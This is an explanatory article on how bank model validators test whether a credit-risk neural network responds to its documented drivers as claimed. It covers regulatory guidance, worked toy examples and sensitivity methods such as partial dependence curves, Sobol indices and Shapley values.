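# Checking whether a neural network follows its documented drivers

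## What a driver test asks, and what changes when the network forms its own features

Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and those estimates help decide who receives a loan and at what price. Before a model goes into use, a validator who is independent of its developers checks whether it works as documented. The documentation usually names the factors that govern the output, called documented drivers, and gives the direction and sometimes the size of each factor's effect. For example, the documentation for a credit model might state that estimated risk rises as a borrower uses more of the available credit limit. The validator tests this statement by changing the factor, running the model again and comparing the response with the documented effect.

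The procedure is simple when every driver is a named variable, an input with its own column and meaning, such as income or loan size. It is harder with a neural network, which during training forms internal patterns from its inputs, called learned features, that nobody specifies in advance or names. The output may depend more on these features than on any single column. A learned feature may also introduce an undocumented driver, a factor that affects the output but is missing from the documentation.

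### The test in US bank guidance

The best-known official description of such testing is in the guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it with technical changes in 2017, according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

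The FDIC's adopted text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, gives validation three core elements: a review of the model's design and the evidence behind it (conceptual soundness), ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis). Sensitivity tests belong to the review of conceptual soundness. Where the method suits the model, banks should make small changes to inputs and parameter values and check that the resulting changes in output "fall within an expected range". They should also vary several inputs at once, which can expose unexpected interactions. Stress tests over a wide range of values, including extreme ones, also help banks find the limits beyond which the model becomes unstable or inaccurate.

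The agencies were mainly concerned with instability, and the warning sign they described is a large change in output after a small change in input. But a range also has a lower end, so a model fails the test if its documentation names utilisation as a driver and its output hardly changes when utilisation rises. It also fails if the output moves in the wrong direction.

Outcomes analysis cannot replace this check. Suppose that in the years covered by the data, borrowers with high utilisation also tended to have many recent credit applications. A model that used only the applications could forecast defaults well and pass a back-test, which compares its forecasts with actual outcomes in a period that the developers did not use. The back-test would not reveal that the model did not use utilisation. The omission would affect the accuracy of the forecasts only when the two factors were no longer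 correlated, perhaps after a change in how people shop for credit.

The 2011 guidance also said that management should have a plan for using the findings and, after a bad result, should consider modifying the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this text with a shorter one, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer spells out sensitivity analysis or stress testing. Its examples of model testing include testing on cases and periods outside the development sample, comparing alternative assumptions, and critically assessing data quality. On conceptual soundness, the agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for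 others. They did not define interpretability measures. The remark suits neural networks because their individual weights seldom have a theoretical basis that a validator could review.

The new guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise banking organisations for not following it. They may still act on violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

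A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions, because both are new and changing fast. The principles still apply to other AI models, so they cover a network that estimates the probability of default from an application, but not a chatbot that answers customers. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", and described the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework sets no expectations for banks.

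Validators of neural networks thus have much freedom in choosing tests and little current US guidance on how to run them. The 2011 wording no longer has official standing, but it remains the fuller account of the procedure. The phrase "expected range" is its weak point for neural networks, because someone has to know beforehand what range to expect.

### From a scorecard to a network

In a traditional scorecard the expectation comes straight from the formula. Let u be utilisation, the share of the credit limit in use, and let the model be

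log-odds = −2 + 3u.

If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of −2 correspond to a probability of about 12 percent. Raising u by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 1.35, whoever the borrower is and whatever else is in the application. One test case would therefore be enough to measure the driver's effect, and further cases would only confirm that the code matches the formula.

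A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that case. One common function is max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and turns negative sums into zero. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and the last layer produces the score. Training adjusts the weights and constants step by step to reduce prediction error. The developers choose the number of neurons but not what each one should respond to.

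Even a network with a single internal neuron can upset a sensitivity test. Let d be the borrower's debt ratio, that is, debt payments as a share of income, and let

h = max(0, u + d − 1)

log-odds = −2 + 4h.

The neuron stays at zero until utilisation and the debt ratio together exceed 1. Above that point, its activation grows with their sum. The same tests now give quite different answers on the two models:

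| Starting case (u, d) | Change | Scorecard: change in log-odds | Network: change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | u up by 0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | u up by 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | u up by 0.3 | +0.9 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | d up by 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | both up by 0.3 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| (0.3, 0) | u up to 1 | +2.1 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | u up by 0.1, d down by 0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |

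A validator who tested only the first borrower would conclude that the network ignores utilisation. For the second borrower, the same step raises the probability of default from about 31 to about 40 percent. Averaging does not help much, because in a portfolio with equal numbers of each type of borrower, the average response is 0.2, which is wrong for every borrower.

The joint test is better at detecting interactions. Raising u or d alone by 0.3 has no effect on the first borrower's score, but raising both by 0.3 adds 1.2. In the 2011 guidance, varying several inputs at once was meant to catch this kind of interaction. Testing an extreme value of one input can miss it entirely. For example, if a borrower with no debt draws the whole credit limit, the score does not change.

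Combined strain, the amount by which utilisation and the debt ratio together exceed 1, drives the output here, but it has no column in the data. The documentation might list utilisation and the debt ratio as separate drivers that each raise risk. That would be loosely correct, since neither ever lowers it, but any fixed effect size given for either would be wrong for part of the portfolio. The last row of the table shows why: raising utilisation and lowering the debt ratio by the same amount leaves strain and the score unchanged.

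### Features as directions, and neurons that several features share

With one neuron, anyone can read combined strain off the formula. A working network may have thousands of neurons in many layers, and a feature may be spread across several neurons. For a given case, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Researchers commonly describe a feature as a direction in this activation space. To measure how strongly the feature is present, they multiply each activation by the matching component of the direction and add up the products. If a feature lies wholly on one neuron, its direction has only one non-zero component.

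Directions allow a layer to hold more features than it has neurons. Take two neurons, whose activations may be negative as well as positive, and three hypothetical features of a loan application:

- a missed payment, in the direction (1, 0)
- irregular income, in the direction (−0.5, 0.87)
- a recent change of address, in the direction (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are as far apart as a plane allows. If a missed payment is the only feature present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Measured along the three directions, they give 1 for the missed payment and −0.5 for each of the others. A following layer that sets negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. When a missed payment and irregular income occur together, each at strength 1, the activations become (0.5, 0.87), and each feature measures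 only half its strength.

This creates two problems for a validator. First, the response to a missed payment now depends on whether income is irregular, although there is no economic reason for the link and no developer added it. Second, changing a single neuron no longer isolates a single driver. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the missed payment entirely, but it also reduces irregular income from 1 to about 0.75 when that is the only feature present.

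This sharing is usually called superposition. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified it in 2022 as a natural way for networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. It became the leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous of these neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition also led researchers to look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite internal activity as a few active features from a large learned list.

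Researchers disagree about how much sharing goes on in current networks. Nick Cammarata, one of the first to draw attention to it, now thinks the field misread the early evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

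More systematic work supports this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related model on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some had mixed roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

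Part of the disagreement comes from whether people measure a neuron's inputs or its effect on the output. A neuron may become active on unrelated inputs and yet contribute the same thing to the output each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and in a question about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even neurons with consistent effects do not keep each fact in one place. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the older view that each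 neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context.

All of these studies concern language models, and the proportions may not carry over to a small scoring network trained on a few dozen columns. A validator would be unwise to assume either that neurons are mixed or that they are clean. Even if they are clean, the main difficulty remains, because a neuron can represent exactly one feature that is not among the documented drivers, as the only neuron in the toy network above does.

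### Where the driver sits in the data

How badly this affects a driver test depends on the form in which the driver reaches the network. The problem is mildest when, as in the toy example, every input is a named variable and the network recombines them internally. The validator can still change utilisation by a known amount and knows what the change means. But there is no single right answer for how the output should respond, so the test has to cover many starting points and change several inputs at a time. Recombination can also produce factors that the developers deliberately left out. Account age, type of employment and purchase categories might together give a reasonably good estimate of an applicant's age, even if the data does not include it.

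Text, images and sequences of events are harder to test because no input column holds the driver. For example, a network might read twelve months of bank transactions, with income stability as a documented driver. Its inputs are individual deposits and payments. If a borrower receives 3,000 every month, a small change in the spirit of the 2011 guidance would be to raise one deposit to 3,600. This reduces stability, since the standard deviation of monthly income rises from zero to about 166. But it also raises average income from 3,000 to 3,050, and either effect could change the score. Raising one deposit by 600 and lowering another by 600 keeps the average at 3,000 and changes only the spread. Even then, the network might respond to the order and dates of the uneven months. Text is harder still, because adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a loan officer's note, while a complete rewording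 may preserve it. The number of altered words is therefore a poor measure of how far the driver has moved.

Embeddings, a third form of input, are easy to underestimate because they look like ordinary data. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that another model has computed from a text, an image or a customer's history. Each number gets its own column, so a validator can raise column 412 by 0.1 and record what happens. But the result has no interpretation, because the documentation contains no expectation for column 412, the property of interest is probably a direction across many columns, and the altered list may not correspond to any text a person could write.

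A more meaningful test is to edit the original text, recompute the embedding and pass it to the scoring model. Information about a driver can be lost in either the embedding or the scoring model. If two notes that differ only in income stability have the same embedding, the scoring model cannot respond to the difference. If the embeddings differ but the scores do not, the difference was lost in the scoring model.

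Running the whole chain requires access to the first model, which often belongs to a vendor. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies acknowledge that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but say that the principles of model risk management still apply. They say sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework for examiners lists embeddings among the new data that a bank may consider in its data governance. Neither text gives a method for working out what a given embedding column means. A bank that can submit edited notes to the vendor's model can at least test the chain from end to end. If it has only a file of stored embeddings, it has no original text to edit and no direct way to change the documented driver.

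## Turning a documented driver into a claim that can fail

Even a validator who can edit the original records needs a specific claim to test. A sentence in the model documentation such as "income stability drives the score" is compatible with almost any result. An invented lending model illustrates how to make that sentence testable.

### The lending case

A bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk that a customer will default on a loan. The network reads 12 months of the customer's bank transactions, each with a date, an amount and a short description, and produces the log-odds of default. The documentation names three drivers, none of which has its own column:

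- income stability, meaning how little monthly income varies around its average
- debt burden, meaning debt payments over the 12 months as a share of income over the same period
- missed payments, meaning the number of scheduled payments that failed

The developers measure stability by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of monthly income divided by its mean. A standard fall in stability raises the CV from 0.05 to 0.25 and leaves the year's total income unchanged. For a customer who earns an average of 3,000 a month, the standard deviation rises from 150 to 750. According to the documentation, this should add 0.2 to 0.6 to the log-odds of default, on average. A 5 percent probability of default would then rise to between 6.0 and 8.8 percent.

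Region is not a documented driver. The documentation allows it to change any customer's log-odds by no more than 0.05, enough to raise a probability of 5 percent to about 5.2 percent. The network does not receive an address, but the names of shops and branches in the transaction descriptions may reveal where a customer lives.

### Six claims in one sentence

In this setting, "income stability drives the score" contains at least six claims:

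| Claim | In the lending case | A result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Changing income stability changes the score | The score stays where it was |
| Direction | Less stability means higher estimated risk | Estimated risk falls |
| Size | A standard fall adds 0.2 to 0.6 to the log-odds | The average addition is 0.05, or 0.9 |
| Population | This holds for all the customers the bank intends to score | It holds for salaried customers but not for the self-employed |
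| Representation | The network represents income stability itself and uses it | The score depends on a proxy, such as a payroll label |
| Exclusion | Nothing undocumented matters beyond the tolerance | A change of region adds 0.2 for some customers |

A network can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. Suppose it counts the months in which income was below 2,000. For a customer who averages 3,000, a standard fall will probably produce one or two such months, and the score will rise, perhaps by the right amount. In that case, a validator who tested only customers near 3,000 would confirm the response, the direction and the size without noticing that the network was only counting months below 2,000. For a customer who averages 9,000, even the lowest-income month will probably stay well above 2,000, so the score will not move.

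### Setting a concept

Comparing different customers cannot settle any of this. Customers with unstable incomes might score 0.9 higher in log-odds than customers with stable ones, but they may also miss more payments and carry more debt, and those factors could account for the whole gap. The notation do(C = c) describes a different comparison. It means that someone sets concept C to the value c, whatever value it had before, and leaves the other concepts alone. If f is the log-odds and E the average over customers, the effect of a standard fall is

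E[f | do(CV = 0.25)] − E[f | do(CV = 0.05)].

Without the "do", the formula would describe the gap between two groups of customers.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied this measure to neural networks. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. When they changed only the colour of a bar, the network's prediction stayed the same, so the concept effect of colour was zero. But an earlier explanation method that relied on correlations gave colour a score of 1.0.

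The definition assumes that one concept can change alone. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. In the lending case, whether the assumption holds depends on how debt burden is defined. If monthly income becomes uneven and loan instalments stay the same, debt burden over the year does not change, but instalments take a larger share of income in the lean months. If the developers had defined debt burden month by month, the validator would have to vary the instalments too, which would make the account look unlike most real ones. Uneven income may also cause missed payments in real life, but the intervention does not change those, so the range of 0.2 to 0.6 covers only the network's own response to uneven income.

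Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the same notation for both inputs and internal representations, writing do(x = x′) for a changed input and do(h = h′) for a changed representation. They checked 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". Readers can also take "drives" to mean more than the evidence supports.

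### What behaviour can settle

A validator can test response, direction, size and population using only inputs and outputs, as long as the edits are sound and the sample covers each group of customers.

A single customer whose log-odds move by 0.2 when only the region changes refutes the exclusion claim, but no finite number of tests can fully confirm it. Suppose region matters for a share ε of customers. The chance that n randomly chosen customers include none of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or at most e^(−εn). To keep that chance below η, the validator needs to test about ln(1/η)/ε customers, a formula that Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives for rare behaviour in AI systems generally. With η at 5 percent, that is about 3,000 customers if ε is one in a thousand and 30,000 if ε is one in ten thousand.

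Even then, the result covers only the population the sample came from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. A bank that expands into a region of seasonal work would be in a similar position. The calculation also applies to one named factor at a time, and nobody can list every undocumented factor. A validator can report that region, age and type of employer stayed within tolerance, but cannot rule out that some other factor matters.

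Behaviour can refute the representation claim, as it would for the network that counts lean months if the validator thinks of testing high earners. But it cannot fully confirm the claim, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small network with feedback between its units and a simple chain without feedback. The two had identical output probabilities for every input when the output was read, so no number of input-output trials could tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

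The claim about mechanism matters because validators test only a small fraction of possible accounts, and two mechanisms that give those accounts the same scores may score other customers differently. Similar accuracy guarantees even less. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that pairs of networks with different training histories but matched accuracy still disagreed on about 3 percent of individual predictions and differed in their internal representations. He and colleagues also compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. A bank that retrains its network therefore cannot assume that earlier findings about its internals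 still hold.

To be testable, a representation claim has to name the internal feature, predict what altering it will do and state what would count as failure, much as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes. The claim also rests on assumptions, such as that altering the feature does not activate another route to the output. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to list these assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section for this.

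### Necessary, sufficient, or only one of the two

"Drives" is also ambiguous between necessity and sufficiency. A factor is necessary for an output if changing the factor changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when that factor is kept and the other changeable information is replaced. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) run repeated trials and score necessity by how often the decision changes when they alter the factor, and sufficiency by how often it stays the same when they keep only the factor. In their tests on language models, the two scores often ranked factors differently.

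Log-odds nearly always move a little when information is removed, so the validator also needs to set a tolerance and decide what replaces that information. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) addresses both. It calls a set of features sufficient if the average output stays within ε of the original when the other features are drawn from a chosen reference population. It calls a set necessary if removing those features brings the output within ε of the baseline for that population, which is stricter than the everyday sense of necessity.

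The only neuron in the small network described earlier responds when utilisation and the debt ratio add up to more than 1. A borrower with utilisation of 0.7 and a debt ratio of 0.6 has log-odds of −0.8. Setting either factor to zero lowers the log-odds to −2, so each factor is necessary for the higher score, but neither is sufficient on its own.

Redundant drivers do the opposite. Suppose a network adds 0.4 to the log-odds if an account shows irregular income or a missed payment, and adds no more if it shows both. For a customer with both, the tests give:

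| Edit | Addition to log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | +0.4 |
| Make income regular | +0.4 |
| Remove the missed payment | +0.4 |
| Do both | 0 |

If either of two factors is enough to produce the output, changing one at a time leaves the output the same, and a validator would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. The same thing happens with internal components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of backup attention heads, where disabling one head changes nothing because another supplies the same information.

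Redundancy also makes the average effect depend on who is in the portfolio. If a share p of customers have missed a payment, making income irregular has an average effect of 0.4 × (1 − p). *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) does the same calculation for a logical OR. When p is 10 percent, the effect is 0.36, which is inside the documented range. When p is 60 percent, as among customers already in difficulty, the effect falls below the range to 0.16, and the same network fails the check. The documentation would be accurate only if it added that irregular income has no effect once a customer has missed a payment.

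Published definitions of the probability of necessity differ enough that a validator should write down the formula used. In *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on time series, the probability counts only cases in which the factor was also sufficient, so it would exclude a driver that works only in combination with another.

### Fixing ranges and controls before the test

Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a version of the claim that fits them. If a standard fall adds only 0.12, they might decide that 0.1 was a reasonable floor, or that the claim was really about direction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical bar beforehand prevents anyone from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The edits, layers and customers should be chosen beforehand for the same reason. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used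 one part of the data to build the tests and another to settle the remaining choices, and analysed a third part only once. A validator can divide customer accounts in the same way.

The rule also has to cover uncertain results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) fixed three bands in advance for its measurements: a clear yes, a clear no and everything in between. In the lending case, the rule could pass the size claim if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect lies between 0.2 and 0.6, fail it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and leave it undecided otherwise.

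The number of accounts needed depends on how close the average effect is to the edge. If responses vary between customers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval extends 1.96 × 0.3/√n on each side of the average. An average of 0.40 would pass with nine accounts, though nine are too few to represent a portfolio. An average of 0.22 would need about 865. He et al. proved a general version of this for claims about mechanisms. Suppose a test has a probability of at most α of accepting a false claim and is sure to accept a true one eventually. To accept a true claim, it needs on average at least log(1/α)/D trials, where D is the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For networks with identical behaviour, D is zero in any behavioural test. He et al. also found that relying on simple estimates from 100 prompts meant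 accepting false claims near the threshold 38 percent of the time.

The plan should include controls for the same reason. *Before the Choice* (2026) recommends specifying positive controls, which are cases where the test should detect something, along with rival explanations and the results that would contradict the claim. For income stability, the validator could apply the edits to a simple model built to depend on stability. If that model's score does not change, the edits are faulty. A matched control could move the same sums of money between dates within a month, leaving every monthly total unchanged. If the network responds as strongly to this as to a real fall in stability, it is probably reacting to the changed dates.

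The choice of control can reverse a conclusion about a model's internals. Eftekharizadeh found a direction inside one language model that seemed to carry a misleading hint about the answer. Altering it had a larger effect than altering a random direction of matched geometry, and the finding would have looked sound if that had been the only control. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

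In Eftekharizadeh's view, a failed test of internals supports only the verdict "not established", because the network might use the concept through a route that nobody tested. The size claim allows a firmer verdict. If a standard fall adds 0.05, with a narrow interval and working controls, the documentation is wrong for the customers tested.

### When the documentation is too vague

Documented drivers often come without a range. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance mentions "established performance thresholds" for comparing outputs with real outcomes. It calls for adequate documentation but does not define how specific a statement about drivers should be. A validator may therefore receive a statement such as "income stability is an important factor" with no definition of income stability and no direction or size for its effect.

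Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses a similar problem with language models that offer explanations of human choices. Unless someone specifies what an explanation is supposed to be right about, no evidence can count for or against it, and any later finding can seem to confirm it. The remedy is to specify that target, the weaker accounts that would fit the same evidence, and the explanation's scope.

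If a bank model's documentation describes a driver vaguely, the validator should first record that as a finding and ask the developers how they measure the driver, what change in it counts as standard, what direction and size of response they expect, for which customers, and with what tolerance. The developers should answer before anyone runs the test. If they can defend a direction but not a size, the validator tests whether the network responds and in which direction, and makes no finding on size. Even the test for a response needs a minimum, because otherwise a change of 0.001 in the network's log-odds would count.

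If the developers have left or the vendor will not answer, the validator can set a provisional range from an older scorecard, default data or the judgement of experienced lenders, and should label it as the validator's own. The range should not come from the network's measured responses, because the network would then be certain to pass. If the validator cannot set even a provisional range, the validation record should say "not testable as documented", which should not count as a pass.

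## Testing through named inputs

Once a claim has a direction, a size and a tolerance, the validator must choose how to measure the network's response. When each driver has its own column, the procedures range from changing one number to sampling the whole range of inputs, and they can give different results for the same network. Several examples below use the small network described earlier, whose log-odds are −2 + 4·max(0, u + d − 1), where u is utilisation and d is debt ratio.

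### Single changes and derivatives

The simplest test compares the output f before and after a change of size δ in one input:

Δᵢ = f(x with xᵢ raised by δ) − f(x)

A documented effect size describes how much the network's output changes when a named input changes, so the validator should start by measuring that change whenever the documentation gives a size. The result holds only for the starting cases and input changes tested.

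The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the limit of Δᵢ/δ as δ shrinks to zero. Software computes it with the chain rule, multiplying the weights and the slopes of the neurons' activation functions layer by layer. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all inputs, but the validator needs access to the weights.

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes software that computes the derivatives for every case in a dataset and summarises them by their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. In a portfolio split equally between the two types of borrower from the earlier example, the derivative with respect to utilisation is 0 for one type and 4 for the other, so the mean is 2, the standard deviation 2 and the root mean square 2.8. For the scorecard, the derivative is 3 for everyone, so the standard deviation is 0. A large standard deviation therefore suggests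 that an input's effect depends on the rest of the application.

Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs first, because a derivative per dollar of income is not comparable with one per point of utilisation. Two networks can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different derivatives, although Pizarroso and colleagues maintain that any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, however it was trained. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a network's output changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. Derivatives also fail for models whose output moves in steps, such as decision trees, because the slope is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses such functions as its example of an uninformative explanation.

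### Response curves

A response curve shows the output across the whole range of an input. For case k, the validator replaces input i with a series of values z, leaves the other inputs x₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ alone and plots the output. This is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average over N cases is the partial dependence curve:

PDᵢ(z) = (1/N) Σₖ f(z, x₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Curves suit claims about direction and thresholds because they show where an effect starts, levels off or reverses. In the small network, the curve for a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.4 is flat until utilisation reaches 0.6, then rises with a slope of 4. For a borrower with a debt ratio of 0.6, the curve starts to rise when utilisation reaches 0.4. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, notes that individual curves can reveal differences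 and interactions that the average hides.

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve uses smaller changes, so each altered case stays close to a real one. The validator divides the input's range into bins. For the cases in each bin, the validator changes the input from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge and averages the resulting changes in output. Adding up these averages from bin to bin gives the curve.

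### When each driver works only through the other

Suppose a network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂

from two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For the average case, (0, 0), the derivative with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is 0, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 as well. Larger changes do not help. Raising either input alone, even to an extreme value, leaves the product at 0. A one-at-a-time test from the average case therefore misses both drivers, although nothing else affects the output. The partial dependence curves are flat too, because the other input averages zero. The ICE curves would reveal the dependence, since each is a straight line whose slope is that case's value of the other input.

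Variance-based indices, usually called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, cover the whole distribution of inputs. If V is the variance of the output, each input has two indices:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / V

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V

The first-order index is the share of the variance that xᵢ explains alone. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every other input is known, so it includes interactions. For the product:

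- The output has mean 0, so V = E[x₁²]·E[x₂²] = 1.
- For any value of x₁, the average output is x₁·E[x₂] = 0. This average never varies, so S₁ = 0.
- For any value of x₂, the variance of the output is x₂², which averages 1, so T₁ = 1.

By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1. The total indices sum to 2 because the interaction counts towards both. A validator who computed only first-order indices would make the same mistake as with the one-at-a-time test. The root mean square of the derivatives is 1 for each driver, so it would also have revealed both.

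Total indices are good for searching many columns for undocumented drivers, but they don't measure the direction of an effect, so f and −f have the same indices. They can also miss rare effects. If region mattered for only one customer in a thousand, its total index would be close to zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the difference between one case's output and the average output among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in set S keep the case's values and the others come from a reference population. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

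φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs. This is the average change from adding input i, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

In the product example, the average output stays at zero when only one input is known and becomes x₁·x₂ when both are known. Each input therefore receives half the product. At (2, 1), the output is 2 and each input receives 1. At (2, 0), each input receives 0, although raising x₂ by 1 would add 2 to the output.

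The sign of a Shapley value is easy to misread. In the scorecard, a borrower with utilisation of 0.3 in a population that averages 0.5 gets a value of 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.6 for utilisation. The value is negative because this borrower's utilisation is below average, not because higher utilisation lowers risk. Shapley values help explain why one applicant's score differs from the average, and they can also help identify inputs to test directly.

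They are also expensive. The table shows approximate costs for 10,000 cases and 20 inputs, with 20 values per curve and 100 reference cases for the Shapley values:

| Procedure | Runs of the network | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time changes | 210,000 | Checking a documented direction or size |
| Derivatives | 10,000 forward and backward passes | Screening many inputs for varying effects |
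| ICE and partial dependence curves | 4 million | Finding thresholds and reversals |
| ALE curves | 400,000 | Drawing curves when inputs are correlated |
| Sobol indices, both kinds | 220,000 | Searching for interactions and undocumented drivers |
| Exact Shapley values | 105 million for each case | Explaining one score, with few inputs |
| Shapley values from 500 sampled sets | 50,000 for each case | Explaining one score, with many inputs |

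SHAP, the usual software for computing Shapley values, relies on sampling and other shortcuts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two UK regulators in which SHAP and feature importance were the explanation methods financial firms used most.

SHAP values are guaranteed by construction to add up to the difference they are meant to explain, so a correct sum is not evidence of a good explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the sums were correct to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations, but sorting numeric inputs into bins shifted the SHAP values by more than their own noise level at every number of bins tested.

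### Correlated inputs

So far, each input could change without the others. In credit data, many columns measure nearly the same thing. In the extreme case, two columns x₁ and x₂ are identical for every borrower in the training data. The four networks below then give the same outputs on that data, but respond differently when someone changes one column alone:

| Network | Raise x₁ by 1 | Raise x₂ by 1 | Raise both by 1 |
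|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 3x₂ | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| 10x₁ − 7x₂ | +10 | −7 | +3 |

These networks fit the data equally well, so the division of credit between the columns is arbitrary and may depend on the random starting point of training. Changing one column at a time also creates borrowers whose columns differ, unlike any in the training data. In the last network, a validator would find that x₂ has the wrong sign, although this would not change any real borrower's score.

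Near-duplicate inputs cause milder versions of the same problem. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of credit models for the research organisation FinRegLab, gives the example of debt and the debt-to-income ratio. A common version of SHAP replaces the two independently, even though a change in debt changes the ratio.

One remedy is to change related inputs together. In the table, this gives +3 for all four networks. The validator can then no longer tell which column in the group matters, and has to decide which columns belong together and how far to move each one. If the documentation names only one of them, the result supports a claim about the group but not about that column. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for grouping by proving that attributions to groups can describe certain very simple functions of one correlated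 group that attributions to single inputs cannot.

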